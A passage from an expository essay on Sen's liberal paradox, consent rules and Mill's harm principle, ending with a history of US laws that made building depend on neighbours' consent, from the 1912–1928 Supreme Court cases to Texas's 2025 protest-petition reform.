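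Another way to avoid the cycle is to restrict the domain. Two people can strictly rank three outcomes in 36 combinations, and only two of these produce a cycle: the one in Sen's example, and the same one with the men's roles swapped. But a method of social choice has to be in place before anyone knows which preferences people will have, and it is hard to justify one that fails when people have preferences like Prude's and Lewd's.

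A critic might prefer to ignore Prude's nosy preference, which would remove the unanimity behind the third ranking. The trouble is that Prude may have a reason other than nosiness. He may be worried about how Lewd will behave after reading the book. His ranking is the same either way, so a method that looks only at rankings cannot tell the difference. (Claude Hillinger and Victoria Lapham attacked the liberal condition instead, disputing in 1971 that liberty covers choices to which other people object.)

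### The same preferences under a consent rule

The cycle appears when rights and unanimity both rank outcomes, which they do not do under a consent rule. Suppose both men answer honestly and somebody proposes every possible change.

If no one is reading the book, Prude refuses any change, since he already has his favourite outcome. If Prude is reading, Lewd has his favourite and refuses any change. If Lewd is reading, he refuses to let the book go unread, but both men agree that Prude should read it instead.

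| Status quo | Change both accept | Final outcome | Pareto-efficient? | Claim left unmet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one reads | None | No one reads | Yes | Lewd's claim to read |
| Prude reads | None | Prude reads | Yes | Prude's claim not to read |
| Lewd reads | Prude reads instead | Prude reads | Yes | Prude's claim not to read, though he agreed |

The consent rule cannot cycle. Both men strictly prefer the result of every change they accept here, so a series of changes that led back to the start would require each of them to prefer the starting point to itself. The rule acts on only one of the three comparisons in Sen's cycle, the one on which both men agree.

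Sen's theorem still applies in the sense that the consent rule cannot satisfy all of his conditions, and the one it fails is minimal liberalism. If Prude were decisive about his own reading, he could avoid reading the book whatever the status quo. Under the consent rule, he can keep "no one reads" if it is the status quo, but he cannot return to it once "Prude reads" is the status quo.

A veto is thus like half of a right, because it lets Prude block a change in one direction without letting him bring about the reverse. Half-rights are weaker than full ones, but that isn't enough to escape the paradox, because Sen also proved the theorem for half-rights. The theorem requires only that Prude can make society rank "no one reads" above "Prude reads" and that Lewd can make it rank "Lewd reads" above "no one reads".

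The consent rule avoids the conflict because it never gives the two men these half-rights at the same time. When no one is reading, Prude can refuse to start, but Lewd can't take the book without Prude's consent. When Lewd is reading, he can refuse to stop, but Prude can't bring about "no one reads". So the status quo determines whose liberty the rule protects. A social ranking doesn't depend on the status quo, so it has to satisfy both claims at once.

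The rule also never ends at "Lewd reads", the outcome when both men exercise their rights. Where liberty and unanimity conflict, it follows unanimity. Sen came to favour the opposite answer. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* recounts that he concluded in 1976 that the conflict shows "the unacceptability of the Pareto principle as a universal rule", though he conceded that a community cannot lightly reject a preference that all its members share. The legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell see such conflicts as a reason to distrust rights and other notions of fairness, since anyone who holds to them must sometimes favour rules that make everybody worse off.

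Sen's example is difficult for Kaplow and Shavell's argument. When Lewd reads the book, he and Prude are both "worse off" only in the sense that each would prefer something else. Lewd has the book he wanted, and Prude is spared reading it. A liberal can reasonably doubt that either has suffered a loss that society should prevent.

### What Prude agreed to

If the status quo is "Lewd reads", Prude consents to reading the book himself. Does this make the outcome acceptable to a liberal?

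Holbo's post quotes a retelling of the story by the philosopher G. A. Cohen, in which Prude and Lewd agree that Prude alone will read the book. Holbo finds nothing illiberal in this, because two people have used their freedom to make a contract, even if it is a silly one. He reads Mill's liberalism as letting people do silly things.

Cohen's retelling, however, leaves out the starting point. Cohen calls "Prude reads" the men's "joint first preference" and concludes that the Pareto principle requires it. But it is only Lewd's first preference. As Cohen's own description makes clear, Prude would most prefer that no one read the book, and the Pareto principle does not rank that outcome against "Prude reads". Prude agrees to read the book if Lewd will otherwise read it, but would refuse if no one would.

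Still, when Lewd is already reading, the agreement looks fair. Lewd is doing something he has a right to do, and Prude, who has no right to stop him, offers something in exchange. Each gives up control of his own reading to influence the other's. In Sen's example, Lewd would rather read the book than leave it unread. If he had no interest in it and had picked it up only to get Prude to read it, Prude would instead be giving in to a threat.

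Prude and Lewd could agree that only Prude will read, but each would then have a reason to break the agreement. Suppose there are two copies, so both can read. From best to worst, Prude ranks the outcomes: neither reads, only Prude reads, only Lewd reads, both read. Lewd ranks them: both read, only Prude reads, only Lewd reads, neither reads. Whatever Lewd does, Prude prefers not to read, and whatever Prude does, Lewd prefers to read. If each decides for himself, only Lewd reads, although both would prefer that only Prude did. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each person's best choice leads to a result that both like less than another they could have reached together.

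A commenter on Holbo's post, dsquared, thinks the example becomes a problem for liberals here. If Lewd picks up a copy a week later, somebody has to make him pay a penalty, backed by the threat of prison. In dsquared's view, there are voluntary contracts that a liberal state should not enforce, such as one that pays a drug addict to be sterilised, so the law has to make value judgements about what people agree to. Another commenter, Rich Puchalsky, objects that the story makes sense only as an understanding between friends, and that no liberal state would enforce a contract about what people read.

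Puchalsky's version is easier for a liberal to accept, because Prude can stop reading whenever he likes. Under a consent rule he can't, because once he has taken the book, "Prude reads" is the new status quo, and any change needs Lewd's consent, which Lewd will not give. The rule holds Prude to an exchange he agreed to once, although nobody asked whether he agreed to be bound by it.

The rule also treats Prude the same way if he never agreed to anything. Suppose a school has always made him read the book. He would like to stop, but Lewd objects, so he has to go on reading. A liberal would object to this much more strongly than to the case where Prude took the book from Lewd, because this time he never consented.

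So Prude's agreement makes "Prude reads" acceptable only if Lewd was free to read, Prude was free not to, and Prude can still change his mind. These conditions concern what each man is entitled to do before anyone asks for consent. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* similarly reconciles liberty with the Pareto principle by letting people give up their own rights. Only Prude, not Lewd, could then waive Prude's right not to read.

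### How nosy people behave

Sen needed only to show that preferences like Prude's and Lewd's are possible. How often the conflict arises in practice depends on how many people have such preferences and what they do about them.

Dave and Dodds (2012), in *Nosy Preferences, Benevolence, and Efficiency*, build a theoretical model in which people have two separate kinds of concern for others: benevolence, about how well off another person is, and nosiness, about what that person does. The two can conflict. If Prude is fond of Lewd, benevolence is a reason to let him enjoy the book, but nosiness is a reason to keep it from him. Dave and Dodds recast a classic social choice problem as a game between such people and work out when the impossibility still arises. They also apply the model to people who care how their consumption compares with others', and identify when such people can overcome the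 resulting harm without government intervention.

Experiments confirm that some people will restrict a stranger's private choices. In *What Motivates Paternalism?*, Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2021) had some subjects decide which payments, made at different dates, other subjects could choose from. The subjects who set the options often removed the earlier payments, even though they could have offered advice instead, and they believed that removing them benefited the choosers.

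People acted as if they wanted to bring others' choices into line with their own ideals. The results suggest that they were not protecting others from a temptation they knew in themselves, because they did not tend to remove the options that they wished they could resist when choosing for themselves. They also removed impatient options when every payment was delayed and nobody could be tempted by immediate cash. Their choices in the laboratory predicted which real paternalistic policies they supported.

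This resembles Prude's wish to keep the book from Lewd. But Prude would also rather read the book himself than let Lewd read it, which is a much stronger preference than wanting to deny someone else an option. Without that stronger preference, he and Lewd would not agree that "Prude reads" is better than "Lewd reads", and the cycle would disappear.

Most people may be less intrusive when they have a gentler way to help. The University of Bergen's *Paternalistic preferences in the United States* summarises an experiment in which 14,000 participants decided whether to intervene when another person was about to make a financial decision based on wrong or incomplete information. More than 80 per cent supported giving the person better information and leaving the choice open, while only a minority supported removing options. That is encouraging for liberals, although information would not have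 satisfied Prude, since Lewd already knows what is in the book.

It is also uncertain whether people in Prude's and Lewd's position would make the exchange that benefits them both, though bargaining experiments give some reason to expect it. *Enumerating Rights* (Ball, Dave and Dodds 2019) reviews a 1982 study by Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer in which pairs of subjects bargained over an externality and reached a Pareto-efficient outcome about 90 per cent of the time. Surprisingly, the person who held the right often accepted less than they could have had by refusing to cooperate. A consent rule relies on people to refuse any change that leaves them worse off than the status quo, and these subjects often did not, at least when bargaining over money.

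Ball and colleagues tested whether people cooperate less after being told they have a right. Their subjects played a game called the battle of the sexes, in which two players each choose between an opera and a boxing match. If they choose the same event, the player whose favourite it is earns 4 and the other earns 3. If they choose different events, each earns 2. Before choosing, both players said whether they wanted to go first. If only one did, that player chose first. Otherwise they chose at the same time. Each of the 121 pairs played 60 rounds together.

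All pairs played by the same rules, but their instructions differed. In 39 pairs, the instructions did not mention rights. In 41 pairs, they told both players that they had the right to go first and could waive it. In the other 41, they told one player that he or she had the right, and the other that he or she could claim it if the first player waived it.

When both players had the right, they chose the same event about 2.4 percentage points less often than when the instructions did not mention rights, and their joint earnings were about 1 per cent lower. First movers were also less likely to choose their partner's favourite event. When only one player had the right, pairs chose the same event about 1.8 percentage points more often than when neither had it. These effects are small. One of the statistical tests, which averaged earnings across pairs in each round, found no significant difference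 between giving both players the right and not mentioning rights.

Neither player in this game had a nosy preference. They cared about each other's choices only because matching paid more. But the result still bears on the exchange between Prude and Lewd, in which both have to give up something they are entitled to. If telling people about their rights makes them slightly less willing to defer, Prude and Lewd may be a little more likely to stay at "Lewd reads", which respects both their rights, even though neither prefers it to "Prude reads". *Experimental Social Choice*, a working paper on nosy preferences and efficiency by Dave, Dodds and colleagues (2011), connects the battle of the sexes with Sen's paradox more directly.

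## The 1971 dispute over whether liberty depends on nobody objecting

Sen's theorem assumes that liberalism lets people make private choices even when others object. In 1971 Claude Hillinger and Victoria Lapham denied this in a three-page comment "by Two Who Are Unreconstructed". They accepted Sen's proof but rejected his condition of minimal liberalism.

Sen's reply, published in the same issue, quotes the main steps of Hillinger and Lapham's argument. They held that liberals defend a person's freedom to choose as long as the choice affects no one else's welfare. Once it does, they wrote, "there is no general presumption in favour of freedom of individual choice." They could not conceive of a liberal principle that would then leave the choice to the individual whatever the majority wanted.

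Economists usually take "welfare" to mean getting what one prefers. By that definition, a neighbour who hates pink loses welfare when the wall turns pink, just as a householder does when factory soot lands on the laundry. Anyone who wants to stop the soot but protect the painter needs a reason to treat the two losses differently, and Hillinger and Lapham knew of no "relatively value free" principle that would provide one. Sen asked why a principle that is supposed to express liberal values should be value free. That is a fair reply, but liberals still have to say which values these are.

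### Sen's "empty box"

Sen's main reply is that Hillinger and Lapham's liberalism requires nothing beyond the Pareto principle and so cannot conflict with it. Suppose the owner wants her wall pink rather than white. If the neighbour doesn't mind, this liberalism protects the owner's choice, but pink is a Pareto improvement, so the strong Pareto principle also ranks it above white. If the neighbour does mind, the Pareto principle leaves the colours unranked, and this liberalism doesn't protect that choice.

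This argument needs the strong version of the principle. The weak version does not rank pink above white when the neighbour is indifferent, so here Hillinger and Lapham's liberalism would add to it, but only the rankings that turn it into the strong version. Those rankings cannot form a cycle. Everyone would have to like each step around the cycle at least as much as the one before, and somebody would have to strictly prefer one step to the one before it, which no consistent ranking allows.

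Sen then asks what such a liberal believes that other people don't. In his view, the typical problem is that a person wants to read a book, wear a dress or express an opinion, and others, perhaps everybody else, think they shouldn't. Hillinger and Lapham's principle does not apply to any of these cases, and Sen readily agrees that his theorem has no bearing on "this empty box which HL call liberalism."

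Hillinger and Lapham ended their comment by reworking Sen's illustration around a different rule, that the "less bloody action should always be preferred." Sen objected that this rule ranks outcomes the same way whatever people want. A right makes the ranking depend on what one person wants. For example, if the owner is decisive between pink and white, minimal liberalism ranks whichever colour she prefers above the other.

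### What happens after an objection

Hillinger and Lapham's liberalism is the Pareto ranking if it is read as a ranking, and the consent rule if it is read as a rule about when a person may act. The owner is free to paint her white wall pink, but only as long as nobody prefers it white, which is the condition under which a consent rule permits the change.

A consent rule and Hillinger and Lapham's position still differ in how they treat an objection. If a neighbour objects to an owner painting her white wall pink, a consent rule keeps it white. Hillinger and Lapham say only that liberalism no longer settles the matter, and they mention the majority's preference, so the owner might still get her way if only one neighbour objects and several like pink. If the wall is already pink, a consent rule protects her better because she can veto repainting. Hillinger and Lapham offer no presumption in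 her favour, because keeping the wall pink also bothers the neighbour.

Saari and Petron (2019), in *Negative Externalities and Sen's Liberalism Theorem*, defend a milder version in which small objections don't count. A person remains decisive unless the choice imposes a "strong negative externality" on somebody, meaning that this other person ranks the rejected option above the chosen one, with at least one other option in between. They prove that no cycle can arise under this rule. They also prove that in every cycle of Sen's kind, each person suffers at least one of these externalities. In the book example, each man's decision about his own reading gives the other man the outcome he ranks last instead of the one he ranks first, so neither may decide.

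Saari and Petron compare their condition to noise laws that take effect only when somebody complains, since people who are only mildly annoyed won't take the trouble. But the number of options someone ranks between two others is a poor measure of how much he minds getting the worse one. If the paint shop sells only white and pink, the neighbour's objection to pink can't count as strong, however much he hates it. If the shop then stocks cream and he ranks it between the other two, his objection counts as strong and the owner is no longer decisive between white and pink, though the neighbour hates pink no more than before. A better measure of strength would fix this, but the owner's right would still depend on how her neighbour felt.

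### Mill on damage and distaste

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill distinguished conduct that harms others from conduct that merely displeases them. He gave society jurisdiction over conduct that "affects prejudicially the interests of others." If somebody merely displeases us, "we may express our distaste, and we may stand aloof", and warn other people about him, but we may not set out to punish him. The neighbour can therefore tell the owner that her wall is hideous and stop visiting her, but he has no say over the paint.

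Mill does not give a veto even to people whose interests are damaged. In his view, the damage makes it legitimate to discuss whether interference would promote the general welfare, and the answer may be no. A consent rule that counted objections only from people whose interests were damaged would still give each of them more power than Mill did.

Mill anticipated the objection that everything a person does affects somebody. He accepted that it often does, but held that the only effects that count are breaches of a specific duty and definite damage, or a definite risk of it. If a man's extravagance leaves him unable to pay his debts, others may punish him for failing his creditors, but not for the extravagance. Nobody should be punished simply for being drunk, but a soldier drunk on duty should be. Mill thought society could bear the inconvenience of vaguer harms "for the sake of the greater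 good of human freedom."

This does not settle the case in which buyers' dislike of pink lowers the price of the neighbour's house. He suffers definite damage, but only because other people have the taste that Mill tells us to disregard. Mill counts loss or damage as a wrong when the rights of the person who causes it do not justify it, so whether the owner wrongs her neighbour depends on whether she had a right to choose the colour.

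Mill was also a utilitarian, so he needed some reason to disregard the neighbour's displeasure. Tarrant (2004), in *Did John Stuart Mill Reconcile Commitment to Liberty*, argues that utility, for Mill, meant more than satisfying people's existing preferences. By choosing for themselves, people develop preferences that they later judge to be better, even if these are harder to satisfy. If that is what Mill meant, Hillinger and Lapham cannot infer directly from the neighbour's dislike that the neighbour's welfare is lower.

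### Green's two relations

Green makes Mill's distinction exact by giving each person two rankings of the possible states of society. One records what the person prefers. The other records how well each state serves the person's objective interests, and Green leaves open what those are. He then defines two relations between a state y and an alternative x:

- x is a *unanimous successor* of y if everyone likes x at least as much as y and at least one person strictly prefers it.
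- x is a *liberal successor* of y if every member of some group likes x at least as much as y, at least one member strictly prefers it, and x serves the interests of everyone outside the group at least as well as y does.

With x Wₖ y for "x serves person k's interests at least as well as y", x is a liberal successor of y if there is a group J such that:

x ≿ᵢ y for every i in J, x ≻ⱼ y for some j in J, and x Wₖ y for every k outside J.

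A unanimous successor is a Pareto improvement. It is always a liberal successor, because J can include everyone, which leaves no outsiders whose interests could suffer. But a liberal successor need not be a unanimous one, since an outsider may dislike a change that does them no damage. If the neighbour merely dislikes pink, then on the white wall pink is a liberal successor of white but not a unanimous one.

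The definition becomes simpler if J contains everybody who does not object. A change is then a liberal successor when somebody wants it and it damages the interests of nobody who objects. This amounts to a consent rule that requires agreement only from people whose interests the change would damage. Green points out that if a preference were enough to create an interest, Mill's criterion would just restate the Pareto criterion, which is in effect Hillinger and Lapham's position.

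Green uses an example with four people and a quantity that can take any value within a range to show how much the two relations can differ. Suppose the quantity is the temperature of a house they share. Persons 1 and 3 like the house warm, but a cool house is better for their health. Persons 2 and 4 like it cool, but a warm house is better for their health.

| Change | Who wants it | Who objects | Effect on the objectors' interests | Unanimous successor? | Liberal successor? |
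|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmer | 1 and 3 | 2 and 4 | Better | No | Yes |
| Cooler | 2 and 4 | 1 and 3 | Better | No | Yes |

No change to the thermostat has unanimous support, so under a consent rule it stays at its current setting. The liberal relation permits every change, including an immediate return to the previous setting.

Mill would hardly have called this liberty, because he held that no number of people may overrule an adult about his own life for his own benefit. Here, persons 1 and 3 may heat the house over the others' objections because the heat is good for the others. The wall example has the same problem. If the owner's interests consist only of her health, income and access, her neighbour may repaint her pink wall white, since that damages none of them. To prevent this, her interests must include control over her own wall. Mill did say that certain interests ought to count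 as rights, and Green's model can include such interests, but whoever uses the model has to add them.

### When the two relations coincide

Green's main theorem gives conditions under which every liberal successor is also a unanimous successor, so that Mill's criterion and the Pareto criterion permit exactly the same changes. These are the conditions with the most substance:

- *Interest-based preferences:* if a change leaves everyone else's interests as they were, a person judges it by its effect on their own interests.
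- *Nonpaternalism:* if a change does not damage a person's interests and everyone else likes it at least as much as the status quo, that person does too.
- *Separability:* how a person weighs the interests of people within one group does not depend on how well off people outside it are.
- *Agreement about interests:* people agree on how much difference a change makes to someone's interests, such as whether moving from a hovel to a cottage matters more than moving from a mansion to a palace.

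The remaining conditions are technical or require enough variety in the available states. One, for example, requires that some change be both good for and welcome to everyone. The shared house lacks this variety, because any change in temperature that benefits one pair harms the other.

The house example also shows why Green needed four people. With only persons 1 and 2, a cooler house would be good for person 1, and person 2 would welcome it, so nonpaternalism would require person 1 to welcome it too. But nonpaternalism applies only when everyone else approves, and person 3 objects, so it requires nothing of person 1.

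The idea behind the proof is easiest to see with two people. Let v₁ and v₂ measure how well a state serves their interests, and suppose that each cares about the other's interests half as much as about their own. Their preferences are then:

p₁ = v₁ + ½v₂
p₂ = v₂ + ½v₁

Substituting v₂ = p₂ − ½v₁ into the first equation gives:

p₁ = ¾v₁ + ½p₂

If a change leaves person 1's interests alone and person 2 likes it, p₂ rises and so does p₁, which means person 1 likes it too and has no reason to object. Green proves that his conditions imply something similar for larger groups, where each person's preference rises with their own interests and never falls because other people get what they prefer. He then shows that several outsiders with undamaged interests cannot object together either. A consent rule in such a community would not threaten private choices that damage nobody, provided people answered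 honestly.

Nosy preferences break these conditions. Suppose a pink wall serves the owner's interests and leaves her neighbour's interests unchanged, and nobody else minds. Nonpaternalism then requires the neighbour to like pink at least as much as white, and he doesn't. Both readers in Sen's book example also break nonpaternalism. If the colour affects nobody's interests, the neighbour also breaks the condition of interest-based preferences, and so does the owner, because both should then be indifferent between pink and white.

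Two neighbours who both dislike pink can satisfy nonpaternalism on this change, since neither is alone in objecting. But they both violate *nonmalevolence*, which means that nobody has a preference against a change that damages no one's interests. Green shows that his conditions together imply nonmalevolence as well.

The theorem therefore applies to streets where the owner needs no protection from her neighbours' tastes. Green had other problems in mind, such as whether the state should give poor people cash or housing. Under his conditions, an efficient transfer never overrides the recipients' preferences about how to use what they receive, so an economist who looks only at efficiency is not neglecting their liberty. He calls this a "limited defense" of studying unanimity. He is less confident about schools and medicine, where people disagree about the relative importance of arithmetic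 and the arts, or of a rare disease of the young and a common disease of the old.

His conditions are sufficient but not necessary for the two criteria to coincide. In one of his examples, the criteria coincide even though neither separability nor agreement about interests holds. But one neighbour who objects to a harmless pink wall is enough to make them conflict, because pink is then a liberal successor of white but not a unanimous one.

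### Private choices that nobody else minds

Some economic theory still defines a private choice much as Hillinger and Lapham did. Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, studies a planner who must combine the preferences of people with different beliefs about what is likely to happen. The Liberalism axiom requires the planner to follow a person's preference between options that are relevant only to that person, such as the colour of their shirt. Formally, options are relevant only to one person if everyone else is indifferent between them. Nakamura lists Liberalism among the axioms weaker than the Pareto principle, which fits Sen's 1971 reply. When everyone else is indifferent, the Pareto principle already requires following the preference of the one person who cares.

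The axiom can still have consequences when the planner accepts only part of the Pareto principle. Suppose Anna thinks the chance of rain is 60 per cent and Ben thinks it is 40 per cent. Carrying an umbrella is worth the trouble to Anna if the chance is at least 55 per cent, and to Ben if it is at least 45 per cent. Anna takes hers, Ben leaves his at home, and neither cares what the other does. Liberalism requires the planner to endorse both decisions. A planner who gave weight to both people's preferences would have to believe that the chance of rain was at least 55 per cent and at most 45 per cent, which is impossible, so the planner must give one of them no weight.

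Nakamura proves a general version of this result. Under the Pareto principle, the planner must use a weighted sum of people's utilities, and must give at least one person a weight of zero unless there is a probability distribution that everyone considers most plausible. Liberalism leads to the same conclusion when combined with a Pareto principle that covers only outcomes that are certain. A weak version of liberalism suits Nakamura's aim of finding how little is needed to produce the impossibility.

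The axiom stops protecting liberty, though, as soon as anyone minds. If Ben slightly dislikes seeing Anna in red, the choice between her red and blue shirts is no longer relevant only to her, so the axiom does not apply. The planner then falls back on the weighted sum, which gives nobody a veto but lets enough mild dislike outweigh Anna's wish about her own shirt. With equal weights, if Anna gains 3 units of utility from wearing red and Ben loses 1, the planner prefers red. If 49 people each lose 0.1 instead, their losses total 4.9 and the planner prefers blue.

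Anna can regain the axiom's protection by paying Ben. Suppose £5 would exactly compensate Ben for her wearing red, and nobody else minds. Ben is then indifferent between Anna wearing blue and Anna wearing red and paying him £5. That choice is relevant only to Anna, so Liberalism requires the planner to respect it. She may wear red if she pays Ben, just as the owner under a consent rule could have her pink wall if she paid her neighbour to accept it.

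## Laws that made building depend on the neighbours' consent

Some American cities have required landowners to get their neighbours' consent before building. In 1887 Chicago adopted a unanimity rule that banned livery stables near homes unless every owner within a set distance consented, according to *The NIMBY Filibuster* (Hersh, 2025), a legal history of such rules. (NIMBY stands for "not in my back yard".) Later laws more often required a majority or two-thirds, counted by how much land people owned. The US Supreme Court ruled on three of these laws between 1912 and 1928.

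### A bay window, a billboard and an old people's home

In Richmond, Virginia, the owners of two-thirds of the property along a street could require a city committee to draw a building line, between 5 and 30 feet from the street, that no new house could cross. In December 1908 a man named Eubank got a permit for a brick house. Three weeks later, when he had assembled the materials but not started building, two-thirds of the owners on his side of the block asked for a line. The committee put it about 14 feet back, level with most of the existing houses. Eubank's bay window crossed it by about three feet, and the city's police court fined him $25.

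In *Eubank v. City of Richmond* (1912), the U.S. Supreme Court struck the ordinance down. The committee had no discretion, and the ordinance set no standard for the neighbours to apply, so they could impose a building line "solely for their own interest or even capriciously." The justices judged the ordinance by the extreme cases it allowed, such as one person who owned two-thirds of a block dictating to everyone else on it, and didn't ask whether these particular neighbours had been capricious.

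Chicago banned billboards on blocks where half the buildings were purely residential, unless the owners of a majority of the street frontage consented in writing. The Thomas Cusack Company, an advertising firm, relied on Eubank's case to argue that this subjected it to its neighbours' whims. In *Thomas Cusack Co. v. City of Chicago* (1917) the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the ordinance. The Illinois courts had found that rubbish collected around billboards and caught fire, and that the boards gave cover to criminals. The Court reasoned that the city could therefore have banned billboards outright, so a clause that let neighbours make exceptions could only help the company. It distinguished Richmond's ordinance, which had let owners impose a restriction on other people's property rather than remove one. Justice McKenna, who had written the Eubank opinion, dissented without giving reasons.

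The third case came from Seattle, where a trust company had run a home for about 14 poor old people since 1914. It wanted to replace the house with a fireproof one for 30, which would cover 4 per cent of a five-acre plot, stand 110 feet from the nearest building and be mostly hidden by trees. Under a 1925 amendment to the zoning ordinance, the company needed written consent from the owners of two-thirds of the property within 400 feet. For a private stable, the same ordinance required consent from the owners of only half the property within 200 feet. The company applied without the consents, and the superintendent of building refused a permit for that reason alone.

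The company won its permit in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Washington ex rel. Seattle Title Trust Company v. Roberge* (1928). The justices found nothing to suggest that the home would injure or annoy anyone. They objected that the neighbours were "free to withhold consent for selfish reasons or arbitrarily", that nobody could review their decision, and that they could block the home by failing to reply.

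If even one neighbour preferred the smaller home, the Pareto ranking does not place either building above the other, so refusing the permit would have been consistent with it. The Court ruled for the company because it held that the Constitution protects an owner's right to put land to any legitimate use. This is the same argument the liberal makes about the white wall.

### Lifting a ban and imposing one

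The distinction in Cusack's case is about the default. In Richmond an owner could build close to the street unless the neighbours acted, while in Chicago nobody could put up a billboard until the neighbours consented. The default can't explain the Seattle ruling, because the company there won even though Seattle's ordinance, like Chicago's, prohibited building until the neighbours agreed.

For a while, lawyers treated the distinction as a matter of drafting. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *A Standard State Zoning Enabling Act* (1926), a model law for states to copy, came with advice that cities wanting to use neighbours' consents should prohibit a building unless a majority consented. According to the advice, a provision that permitted the building on condition that a majority consented would be void, although the two wordings allow exactly the same buildings.

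Two years later, the justices decided the Seattle case mainly on the question of harm, but they also gave some weight to the law's wording. They reasoned that by permitting the home with the neighbours' consent, the city had shown that it thought the home compatible with the public interest. Hersh concludes from the three cases that neighbours may not impose new restrictions, and that they may waive an existing one only if it covers something inherently offensive.

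A city that has a good reason to ban something can sensibly let the people who would suffer the harm accept it. If the thing is harmless, the only reason left to stop it is that the neighbours object. This comes close to Mill's distinction between damage and distaste. A billboard's neighbour may fear a fire, while a neighbour of the Seattle home may just not want poor people nearby. A law requiring the neighbours' consent for the pink wall would probably fail as Seattle's did, unless somebody could show that pink paint did damage.

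The Court's distinction is cruder than Mill's, though, because it depends on whether a building is harmful, whatever the neighbours' reasons for objecting. Once billboards counted as harmful, a Chicago property owner could refuse consent to one because he disliked the brand it advertised, and no official would ask for his reason. The justices also looked for signs that the Seattle home would cause "annoyance", which Mill would not have accepted as a ground for interfering.

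These rulings protect an owner only against her neighbours. The Seattle ruling left open whether the city could have excluded the home through a general zoning law. A year earlier, in *Gorieb v. Fox* (1927), the U.S. Supreme Court had upheld set-back lines required by a city's own ordinance. So Eubank might lawfully have lost his bay window if the city council had drawn the line itself. A council has public duties and must act reasonably, which a neighbour is not obliged to do.

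In the same years, some cities let neighbours use this power to exclude people by race. The Court barred cities from racial zoning in 1917. Hersh recounts that Indianapolis and New Orleans responded with laws that kept Black people from moving into white neighbourhoods unless a majority of the white neighbours agreed. These laws let neighbours object to who would live next door, rather than to a hazard such as fire or rubbish. The Court struck down the New Orleans law in 1927.

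### What unanimity would have added

None of the three ordinances required unanimity, which greatly affected how much power each objector had. Suppose nine people own equal plots around a site, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of refusing consent. One neighbour's refusal decides the outcome if it blocks a project that would have gone ahead with their consent.

| Consent required | Refusals that block the project | Chance of a block | Chance that one neighbour's refusal makes the difference |
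|---|---|---|---|
| Majority (5 of 9) | 5 | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Two-thirds (6 of 9) | 4 | 0.8% | 3% |
| All nine | 1 | 61% | 43% |

Moving from two-thirds to unanimity makes each objector about 13 times as likely to decide the outcome. An objector who needed three others to block construction under the two-thirds rule can block it alone under unanimity. Real neighbours talk to each other, so their refusals would cluster, and the two-thirds rule would block construction more often than the table shows. These laws counted land rather than people, so anyone who owned more than a third of the land already had a veto under a two-thirds rule.

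In Eubank's case, by contrast, the neighbours needed agreement to impose the line, and he owned part of the block himself. If Richmond had required a unanimous request, he could have kept his bay window by refusing to sign.

### Protest petitions

A weaker form of neighbour consent survived the Seattle ruling. New York City's zoning code of 1916 introduced the protest petition, and the Commerce Department's model act spread it to other states. Under the model act, a zoning change normally needs a majority of the city council. It needs three-quarters of all the council's members if a protest is signed by the owners of 20 per cent of the land inside the affected area, or of the land just behind it or directly opposite. The drafters argued that zoning has to be stable to be worth anything. About twenty states still have such laws.

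State courts have upheld protest petitions because a council can override them, whereas the Seattle neighbours' refusal was final. Hersh finds this reasoning too formal, since in some councils a supermajority is so hard to assemble that the petition alone can stop a project. The neighbours can't veto a change themselves, but on a council of 11 their protest raises the number of votes needed from six to nine, which lets three members defeat a change that eight support.

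In 2021 a charity in Tulsa, Oklahoma, applied to turn several floors of a failed hotel into housing for low-income veterans. City planning staff supported the idea, but neighbours including Walmart and Oral Roberts University blocked it (Furth and McKinley, 2022, *Rezoning Protest Petitions Are Ripe for Reform*). In San Antonio, Texas, an affordable housing project lost tens of millions of dollars in tax credits because the council could not get a supermajority, according to Peck (2025), in *New Texas housing laws cut red tape, but don’t guarantee more housing*.

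The overall effect of petitions is harder to measure. Hersh cites a 2008 survey of North Carolina in which neighbours protested only 8 per cent of proposed zoning changes. Councils approved 52 per cent of the protested projects, compared with 76 per cent of all projects. Part of that gap must arise because neighbours protest against worse projects, which councils might have rejected anyway. But Texas developers told researchers that they had stopped proposing projects in affluent areas, and the approval figures don't include projects that were never proposed.

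### The Texas change of 2025

Texas adopted its protest rule in 1927, and it caused little trouble for most of a century. In 2019 Austin's council voted seven to four to give preliminary approval to a citywide plan that would have allowed more flats and duplexes. More than 14,000 property owners filed protests. The city argued that protest rights did not apply to a citywide change, and homeowners sued. A judge ruled for the homeowners and nullified the council's votes.

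Critics of the rule called it the "tyrant's veto", as KTTZ's *Texas lawmakers finalize bill limiting property owners' right to protest new homes* (2025) reports. In 2025 the state rewrote it. House Bill 24, the Texas Legislature's *Relating to procedures for changes to a zoning regulation or district boundary*, took effect on 1 September of that year. Previously, a protest from the owners of 20 per cent of the land inside the area, or of the adjoining land within 200 feet, always meant a three-quarters vote. The new thresholds are:

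| Who protests | Type of change | Share of land needed | Votes then required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners inside the area | Any | 20% | Three-quarters of all members |
| Adjoining owners | More housing | 60% | Majority of all members |
| Adjoining owners | Anything else | 20% | Three-quarters of all members |

"More housing" covers changes that add no commercial or industrial uses, apart from a limited amount on the ground floor. Citywide changes are exempt from protest, as are some other broad changes that allow more homes.

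The last column matters more than the rise from 20 to 60 per cent. For a change that only allows more homes, adjoining owners can no longer trigger a supermajority, even if they all sign. They can at most require a majority of all the members rather than of those who turn up, so that an absent member counts as a "no".

Texas has ended up sorting buildings roughly as the Supreme Court did. Neighbours keep a strong protest against shops and factories, which are more likely to harm them, but lose it against homes. The version that the Texas House Land & Resource Management Committee's *Bill Analysis* describes would have weakened their protest against every kind of building. In both versions, owners keep full protection when the council wants to rezone their own land, which a liberal should like.

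### The case for asking the neighbours

New buildings often harm the people next door, for example by blocking light, bringing traffic or lowering the price of their houses. John Bryant, a Democratic state representative from Dallas, also appealed to fairness, urging colleagues to leave homeowners the protection that was in force when they bought (The Texas Tribune, 2025). Someone who paid extra for a house because nobody could easily build a warehouse beside it loses money if the rule changes.

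American homeowners generally have no legal right to keep the zoning around them unchanged, but courts have sometimes treated the power to protest a change as if it were part of the protester's property. In a case that Hersh discusses, the Kansas Supreme Court began from the principle that judges should read zoning laws in the property owner's favour. It then applied this principle to the protesting owners rather than the owner who wanted to build.

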